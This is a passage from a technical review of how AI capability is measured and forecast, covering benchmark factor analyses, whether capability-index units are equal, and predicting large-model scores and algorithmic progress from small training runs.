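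Before the analysis, Zhu decided that release date would count as a large part of the dominant factor if the share fell by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reports the test as failed. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop meets the threshold. The sample then has 89 rows, and the share starts at 90.2% and falls by 24.1 points. One likely reason is that configurations of the same model share a release date, so the date cannot explain differences between their scores.

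The uncertainty matters more than the pass or fail. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with both a large effect of release date and no effect. The factor's strong association with date is better established. The adjustment removes some real improvement, because later models are better. The test concerns what the models have in common beyond that improvement, and by the central estimate one factor still dominates. That factor could reflect differences in model size. Zhu cites an earlier analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard in which adjusting for scale reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

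Studies disagree about how many factors lie behind the scores. Zhu's review includes studies that found one general factor among 591 models, three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. It notes that the count depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to changes over time in the models tested. A count of factors therefore describes a particular set of models and benchmarks, and is poor evidence about how any one model works.

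### Whether more numbers predict better

A more practical test is whether a second or third number per model improves predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid or office work, such as GDPval, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%.

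The gain is small but statistically clear, and it remained when Zhu kept one row per model. It also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, so it does not show that economic work needs a separate ability. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, though those methods predicted worse overall.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided the problem of missing scores by running every test themselves. They gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their formula gives each model a general ability that counts for every question, plus three further abilities that count for some questions more than others:

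P(correct) = σ(α·(G + k₁S₁ + k₂S₂ + k₃S₃ − D)).

G is the general ability, S₁ to S₃ are the other abilities, and each question has its own weights, k₁ to k₃. In each trial, the researchers fitted the questions' parameters on 55 models. They then gave the program a few answers from each of the ten remaining models and used it to predict those models' scores on tasks they had not taken. After 16 well-chosen questions, the average error over 112 such tasks was less than 7 percentage points.

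The program picked each question according to the model's earlier answers. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. In the formula with one ability, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), so a question the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives about a fifth as much information as one at 50%. For the same reason, saturated benchmarks add little information to an index.

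Using several abilities gave better predictions than using one, and the advantage grew as the program was given questions from more kinds of task. But Krumdick and colleagues kept a general ability in the formula because their own factor analysis supported one. They also fitted the parameters so that the general ability alone would predict as well as possible. The tasks were new only to the ten held-out models, since the program had data on how the other 55 answered them. The result is therefore good evidence about predicting a new model's scores on existing tasks, but much weaker evidence about predicting scores on untried tasks. The main analysis also left out reasoning models.

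A single benchmark is a much poorer guide than an index. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores on SWE-bench Verified and on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten developers. The correlation was 0.72 and the fitted line was

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

The line predicts 82% on GPQA for a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench. The 95% prediction interval is 16.2 points either way, or about 66% to 98.5%, which covers both mediocre and leading models. Five models released after the data were frozen fell inside the interval, but its width makes this a lenient test. When Amin left out one developer at a time and predicted its models' scores from the rest, the average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic.

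The errors differ by developer. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA than the line predicts and Anthropic's 6.9 points lower, which fits the specialisation that Ho and colleagues saw. But the error is not fixed for each developer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line, while its Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.5 points above it. Letting GPT-5.4 use more compute while answering raised its score by 7.8 points relative to the line, without retraining. Most of the scores come from the developers themselves, so differences in testing may explain part of the pattern.

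Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For each index, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and estimates a new capability from the scores in that domain. A model's score in mathematics can then be compared directly with its general score, but the difficulties and slopes still come from a fit that assumed one capability.

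### Adding people to the scale

The single scale fails most clearly when the test-takers include people. In 2026, researchers added results for humans, from average people to committees of experts, to the ECI's data. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single number per test-taker can't rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

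The researchers therefore estimated four skills for each model and human group. They interpreted these skills from the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and answering the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-skill version. In the summer of 2026, it placed the best models above every human group in scientific knowledge but below domain experts in abstract reasoning. The models lead in science partly because they can recall facts from many fields. Skilled people without training in the field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

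Fitting four skills also requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the same fit found different sets of skills. The runs agreed on the skills only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agent work. The evidence here is strong against a single dimension but much weaker for these particular four skills.

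A single number loses fairly little information when it is used to compare language models with one another, but much more when it is used to compare models with people, so a point on the ECI scale cannot represent "human level" in general.

### Whether the scale has equal units

Even if one capability did lie behind the scores, measuring how fast it grows would require a scale with equal units. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has equal units, so these measures can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

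If an index stands at 0, 1 and 3 at the start of three successive years, progress was twice as fast in the second year as in the first. Raising e to the power of each value gives 1, 2.7 and 20.1, which makes progress about ten times as fast in the second year. Taking square roots instead gives 0, 1 and 1.7, which makes progress slower in the second year. All three scales rank the models identically and, with suitably adjusted curves, predict identical benchmark scores. "Twice as fast" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone justifies one of the scales.

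The S-curve determines the spacing of the ECI, and it counts a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark as exactly twice a rise from 50% to 60%. The cut-off straight line counts the two rises the same, and Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit equally well. The choice makes little difference to the broad trend, as Lewis accepts. The greater difficulty is that equal steps on even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions need not be equal steps in what people mean by capability.

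In a fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues put the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, or that sparse data made the older estimates unreliable. According to *General capability*, the mismatch needs no explanation, because the distance between models on the scale doesn't measure how impressive the improvement is.

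Measuring capability by time horizon still leaves a choice of scale, even though minutes are real units. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with its capability index, with an R-squared of 0.85. One unit on their original scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so steady growth on the index is exponential growth in minutes. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6, with 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it amounts to only 1.3 doublings out of many. Lewis suspects that the exponential reflects people more than AI, since the time a person needs grows steeply as tasks become harder for that person.

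Even if all this is true, the ECI can still serve much of its purpose, because equal steps on it have a definite meaning. Ten points add 2.1 to a model's expected log-odds on ARC-AGI, whether it starts at 130 or at 140. A claim that progress doubled in speed is then a claim about the odds of success on benchmarks. This is narrower than a claim about "capability", but it is still meaningful and testable.

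The best reply concerns sudden changes. Let x be the index and f any smooth relabelling that preserves the order of the models. By the chain rule, the rate of progress on the new scale is

f′(x) × (rate of progress in x).

If the rate in x suddenly doubles, the rate on the new scale doubles too, because f′(x) is the same just before and just after the change. The relabelled ratios in the example above differed so much because they compared whole years, during which f′(x) changed. Switching scales can therefore hide a gradual acceleration but not an abrupt one, as long as f′(x) is not zero at that point.

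This protects the index only if the scale has no kink, and Lewis doubts that. Benchmark designers aim at tasks that current models do badly on, and since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If they also gave more weight in the index to what reasoning models do well, steady progress could appear to speed up where the newer tests replaced the older ones. Lewis grants that the difference in slopes could arise without distorting the index. The newer tests may separate models better, in which case the fit allows for it correctly, or the older tests' slopes may look shallow because recent models score close to the maximum.

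Researchers can test for such a kink by refitting the index on different benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimated rate of progress at the frontier mostly stayed within 20% of its usual value, so a few unusual tests probably don't account for the result. This does not resolve Lewis's worry, because the random subsets share the same shift towards reasoning. A better check would use benchmarks with the same mix of skills at every level of difficulty.

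Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so thermometers made with them disagree between their fixed points, and physicists needed a theory of heat to settle which scale was right. Lewis thinks AI research might one day find such a theory, but sees few independent fixed points to build it on. Until then, forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting scores on named benchmarks, which do not depend on how the index spaces its units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends following concrete milestones, or measures such as what people will pay for a better model. These are more meaningful than an index, but they arrive later and are harder to measure.

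## Whether small models predict the scores of larger ones

Before a large training run, a developer can try out the planned recipe on small models, keeping the data and methods fixed and changing only the scale. Fits across published model families, by contrast, mix different data and methods. Small runs can forecast a large model's loss very accurately, but researchers disagree about how well these runs forecast its benchmark scores.

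### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

The traditional method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, has two steps. The developer fits a power law to the losses of the small models and extends it to the planned compute. A second curve then converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, write a common version of the second curve as

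score = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))),

where L is the predicted loss, b is the lowest score, a is the distance from there to the highest, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. The value of k is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Suppose that b is 25%, a is 75 points, L₀ is 1 and k is −5. A predicted loss of 0.80 then gives a score of 80%. If the loss turns out to be 0.84, the same curve gives 77%. An error of about 5% in the first step therefore changes the predicted score by three points, before any error from the second step.

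Developers often measure the loss on the benchmark's own questions, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This probability can rise steadily in small models that still choose the wrong answer nearly every time.

Krajewski and colleagues also describe forecasts by others. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on the programming test HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It fitted a power law directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem), without using the loss. Performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale, even though the average did. For Llama 3, Meta first predicted the probability of the correct answer from compute, then used that probability to predict accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9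 billion parameters and found that the logarithm of the error, averaged over many tasks, fell almost in a straight line with the loss.

Forecasting single tasks is harder, because there is no average to smooth out the fluctuations. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, forecast individual task scores for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. It used a "ladder" of small models of increasing size, which together took about 1% of the compute of the two target models. On four multiple-choice tasks, the two-step forecasts were within two points of both targets' scores. Errors were larger on other tasks, where scores also tended to fluctuate more between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

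By 2026, the first step, predicting loss, could be very precise. Marin's *About Delphi* describes Delphi, a series of openly released models trained with 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The Marin team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before the result was known, using runs with 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2%, which would be an error of 0.004 on a loss of about 2. Gopher and Chinchilla differed by about 0.03 in loss and seven points on MMLU, so at that rate an error of 0.004 corresponds to about one point.

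The second step, predicting accuracy from loss, was harder for Marin. Models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP scored close to chance on the benchmarks, so Marin could not use them to fit the curve and used other developers' models instead. The forecast therefore assumes that the same loss corresponds to the same accuracy across developers, although small runs are supposed to avoid the need for such comparisons.

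### Fitting the score directly

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that going through the loss makes forecasts worse, because the second step amplifies the errors of the first. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the score Q directly to compute C:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α.

A and α are constants for each benchmark, and on multiple-choice tests Q is the score corrected for guessing. If a model scores 50% and one with ten times the compute scores 60%, the formula predicts 69% after another tenfold increase and 76% after one more. The curve of score against the logarithm of compute is a lopsided S that is steepest at a score of 37%, whereas a fit that is linear in log-odds gives a curve that is steepest at 50%.

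They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science exam questions (0.5 points), and largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems (5.6 points).

Krajewski and colleagues report that the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0% over all benchmarks, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. But their results for the twelve individual benchmarks average 4.7% for the direct formula, and only the six multiple-choice tests come close to 2.0%. The comparison may therefore mostly reflect those six tests.

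Bhagia and colleagues had instead found one-step fits less robust, but the two teams ran different tests. Krajewski's main formula applies to a fixed 20 training tokens per parameter, and his team extrapolated it less than sevenfold. Bhagia's target models had roughly 400 and 600 tokens per parameter, and his team extrapolated much further from the small models. Krajewski and colleagues also replaced compute with separate terms for model size and data, which let the ratio of tokens to parameters vary. The average error on held-out runs was then 1.8 points, but that test only went up to 160 tokens per parameter, far below Bhagia's targets.

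### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Small models would be useless for forecasting if abilities appeared without warning at a scale nobody had reached. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers, or from tests with too few questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) summarises both sides.

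Scoring can produce a jump. Suppose, for example, that every correct answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right independently with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The model's score is then p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
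| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 81.7% |

Accuracy per token rises smoothly, and a test that counted wrong tokens would show steady progress. The exact-match score hardly moves at first, then climbs from about 0.11 to 0.82 as accuracy per token goes from 0.80 to 0.98. On a test of only 100 questions, a model with an accuracy per token of 0.50 would have a 91% chance of getting none right, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

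Taking logarithms in this example gives −ln(Q) = 10·(−ln p). If the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of compute, then −ln(Q) falls as a power of compute with the same exponent. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this form because it matched the data, and they do not offer a mechanism. Unlike those in this example, real answers differ in length and difficulty, and their errors are not independent.

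The exact-match score is still hard to forecast, even though a better metric helps explain the jump. If a forecaster expects an accuracy per token of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.93, the exact-match score on ten-token answers will be about 48% instead of 60%. The jump can also matter in practice, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

Some jumps in scores remain after a change of metric. Krajewski and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who explain certain jumps by loss thresholds, where a model doesn't improve on a task until its loss falls below a threshold. One would also expect such jumps if models learn some skills all at once, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

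### Forecasting when small models score near zero

If all the small models score close to zero, many different S-curves fit their scores equally well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics contest. A curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

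They make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount, until even small models get some answers right. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Without help, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

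They then fitted scores to compute and help together. Leaving out the terms for a floor and a ceiling, the formula is

score = σ(β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃),

where H is the amount of help and σ converts log-odds into a score. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 10, showing the model another tenth of the solution would raise its score as much as ten times the compute. The scores with help reveal how steeply performance rises with compute. To forecast the score on the original benchmark, the researchers set H to 0.

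This formula was fitted to Delphi models with at most 10^20 FLOP, using hints from a stronger model. It predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points, though that model had 1,000 times as much compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main analysis, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

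The gap between 4.3 and 21 probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers left out cases in which every model in a family scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has more information to work from. Many of the tests also reuse the same few families with more or fewer models in the fit, so they are not independent. Only Delphi was designed as a ladder with a single data recipe, and its forecasts depended on repeated training. Averaging several runs at most compute levels gave a mean error of 3.3 points over nine fits, while using only the original run at each level gave 10.2. A developer with one run per size could get much less accurate forecasts.

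Hints also require a correct solution to every question. Developers have those for school mathematics and contests, but they will be harder to obtain for problems at the limit of what experts can do, where a forecast would be especially useful.

### The wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests avoid the all-or-nothing problem of long answers, but their scores have a different weakness. A model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still move from right to wrong, because its choice also depends on the other options. Suppose that two models give these probabilities to the four options in a question:

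| | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 each | right |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.005 each | wrong |

The probabilities add up to much less than 1 because the models also assign probability to text that is not among the options. The larger model assigns the correct answer twice as much probability as the smaller one does, and its loss on that answer falls from 3.91 to 3.22. But the correct answer's share of the total probability on the four options falls from 50% to 40%, and the larger model picks a wrong option. Predicting which option a model will pick therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

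Schaeffer and colleagues measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between a model's training compute and its result on each question, using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

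Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). This score gives partial credit, but it did not restore the smooth trend because it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Forecasting multiple-choice scores may therefore require separate scaling laws for wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues think such laws are possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows.

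These correlations are for single questions, and fluctuations on hundreds of questions can largely cancel out in the total score. On the same ARC-Challenge benchmark, Krajewski's direct formula had an average error of 0.7 points. The argument about wrong options explains why compute is a poor predictor of performance on any one question and why short tests give noisy trends, but the score on a whole benchmark can still be predictable.

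Whether small models predict the scores of larger ones also depends on the format of the test. Bhagia and colleagues made successful forecasts with a format in which the researcher compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the written-out answers. They found that small models could not predict the scores of larger ones in another common format, in which the model sees all the options and must reply with a letter. To do well in that format, a model has to connect each letter with its answer, and a small model may know the answer without being able to do this.

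### How many tasks follow a clean trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often task scores follow the smooth curves that forecasters rely on. They reanalysed the results of Gadre and colleagues on 46 tasks. For each task, they looked for a straight-line relationship after a transformation of the loss, such as

y = a·e^(c·x) + b,

where y is the task score and x is the loss on a separate validation text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed such a trend closely. The researchers divided the other 28 into five groups:

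- inverse: larger models do worse
- nonmonotonic: scores rise and then fall, or the reverse
- noisy: scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless: scores have no clear relationship with loss
- breakthrough: scores stay flat and then rise steeply, in an S-curve

The 39% depends on this definition of success. Breakthrough tasks count as failures because an S-curve is hard to extend from its flat part, but the two-step method often uses an S-curve and can work once some models score above the flat part. The largest of Gadre's models had 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks without a trend might show one among larger models, though that would not help a developer who has only small models.

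Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of validation text can change which training data look better. Researchers need a common text to compare models trained on different data. When they measured loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on C4 followed the same curve of score against loss as models trained on another collection, RedPajama, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code.

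Each comparison used the same benchmark scores and changed only the loss on the horizontal axis. A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on programming languages even if they do equally well on ordinary English. This is a serious problem for a developer choosing between datasets, but it matters less to one who has already chosen the data and wants to forecast a larger model's scores.

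Other details of the set-up can change the trend too. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten shared tasks. They measured the loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints on C4 so that they could plot both sets of models against the same loss. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two teams had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. Magnusson's models also covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

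Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects that supplied all the data may share biases. They also say their result describes current practice, which better methods could improve.

### When forecasts from small models have worked

A year later, two of the three researchers, Lourie and Cho, argued with colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that part of the problem is poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. With only 4 combinations of settings per model size, the law was not visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

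Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Small models therefore tend to look worse than they should, which can make the benefit of scale seem too large.

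These results concern loss. To draw conclusions about tasks, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also advise caution about extrapolating exact losses from very small models, because small errors compound. They recommend using experiments on small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows. In their example, they found that placing the transformer's normalisation layers before its other operations worked better as models got larger.

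A more flexible predictor can also help with irregular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of open models instead of choosing a curve in advance. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves based on loss. But the network needs earlier accuracy measurements, so predicting an ability before any model shows it remains difficult.

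Accurate forecasts seem to depend less on how much larger the target model is than on whether the small models have begun to succeed at the task. On GSM8K, an ordinary curve predicted a score 12 points too low for a Delphi model with only ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit, because most of the smaller models scored near zero. Bhagia's forecasts extrapolated much further and were still within two points on four multiple-choice tasks, though the errors were larger on the others. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only beyond an amount of compute that varied by task.

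That threshold also depends on the training data. Krajewski's main mixture was 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When the team trained on C4 alone, scores on eight general tasks still fit the formula well, but scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance. Adding mathematics to the data for the large run therefore changes what the small runs can predict.

Most of these tests stop at pre-training, but developers train frontier models further before releasing them. Krajewski and colleagues expect instruction tuning and similar stages to require new formulas, and they did not test mixtures of experts, the design of DeepSeek's large models. van Adrichem and colleagues did forecast scores for post-trained models, but each family had only five or six sizes, which its developer had not trained as a scaling experiment. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the error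 came from their method and how much from differences in how the models were made.

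## Whether compute can be separated from better methods

Compute, data and methods have improved together over time in released models, unlike in small training runs with a fixed recipe, so a regression can estimate how much each contributed to benchmark scores only by making assumptions. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data about equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

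### Two ways to split the same gains

Suppose that a developer releases one model a year and raises training compute about fivefold each time. Let x be the number of powers of ten by which a model's compute exceeds the first model's, and t the number of years since the first release. Here are two invented formulas for the models' benchmark scores:

- Fit A: log-odds = −1.5 + 0.9x + 0.10t
- Fit B: log-odds = −1.5 + 0.3x + 0.52t

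| Year (t) | Extra compute (x) | Actual score | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 31% | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 51% | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 66% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Fits A and B both have an average error of 0.7 points, but compute accounts for 86% of the total gain in fit A and 29% in fit B. The date, which stands for better data and methods, accounts for most of the gain in fit B. The compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 1.3 a year in fit A and by a factor of 54 a year in fit B.

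The formulas agree so closely because x is almost exactly 0.7t. Lowering the compute coefficient by 0.6 and raising the yearly coefficient by 0.42 changes the predictions only in years 2 and 3, when compute is slightly off its trend, and an error of a point or two in the scores is enough to obscure the difference. If compute is on trend in year 5, both formulas predict 90%. But for a model with the methods of year 4 and the compute of year 0, which nobody has built, fit A predicts 25% and fit B predicts 64%.

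In real data, compute and date are usually not perfectly correlated. The 809 models in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, for example, include small and large ones from every period. But the regression still relies on the assumption that, among models from the same period and developer, larger ones do not have systematically better or worse methods.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how differences in developers' skill that the data do not record can bias a regression's estimate of yearly progress in methods. The estimate is too low if more skilled developers also use more training data, because the effect of their skill is then attributed to the data, and too high if they use less. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5,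 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how widely skill varies.

### How fast the required compute falls

In their Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues try to get around the problem by measuring the effect of compute only within model families that share data and methods. Their equation is

capability = k·ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability per unit of its natural logarithm, and b is the quality of a model's data and methods. Three Llama families with four models each gave an average k of 0.168, on the scale that puts GPT-5 at about 2.6. Once k is known, each model's b follows from its capability and its compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The researchers left out distilled models, which learn partly by imitating a stronger model.

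Now hold capability constant while b rises by Δb. The older methods need compute F₁ and the newer ones F₂, so

k·ln(F₁) + b = k·ln(F₂) + b + Δb, which gives F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k).

With the published values, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year. If the compute used grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year, compared with 0.297 from better methods. By this estimate, compute and better methods have contributed about equally at the frontier, whereas Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the gain to compute.

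The sixfold figure depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used for k | k (rounded) | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in required compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The intervals run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. One possible reason is that Meta used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones, which would make k too low.

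Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects other estimates, whose error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give an older, much-cited estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They multiplied the parameters and training tokens in the Chinchilla loss formula by factors that grow with the calendar year. They fitted this to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using loss on standard collections of text instead of benchmark scores. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while actual compute grew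 about a millionfold. The researchers warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. They also could not tell whether models had learned more efficiently or had received better data.

Whitfill thinks this estimate may be far too high. The fitted exponent for data was about 0.04, whereas DeepMind's experiments gave about 0.37, and an exponent that is too low exaggerates progress in methods. A first-pass calculation suggests that progress was overstated by a factor of nine, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. But the preferred formula in the 2024 paper leaves out the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. This omission lowers both the exponent and the yearly effect, so the halving time, which depends on their ratio, may not change much. The researchers report that including the term made little difference to the halving time. The factor of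 nine is therefore probably too large, though the selection problem remains.

The researchers also tried around 90 versions of their equation. In some, progress made the curve steeper instead of shifting it by the same factor at every scale. These versions predicted the scores of models left out of the fit nearly as well as the preferred version did, with an R-squared between 0.88 and 0.91, compared with about 0.91, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether new methods help large models more than small ones.

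### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared modern transformers with early ones and with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. All the models were small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters.

The changes made to transformers since 2017 acted much like a fixed multiplier on compute, because the loss of old and new versions fell at almost the same rate as compute grew. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

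A steeper scaling law produces this pattern. Suppose that the reducible loss is A₁·C^(−a) for the old method and A₂·C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. If the old method needs compute C₁ to match the new method at C₂, then A₁·C₁^(−a) = A₂·C₂^(−b), and the compute factor is

C₁/C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a) · C₂^(b/a − 1).

If the exponents a and b are equal, the last term is 1 and the factor is the same at every scale. If b is 20% larger than a, the factor grows as C₂^0.2, so it quadruples with each thousandfold increase in compute.

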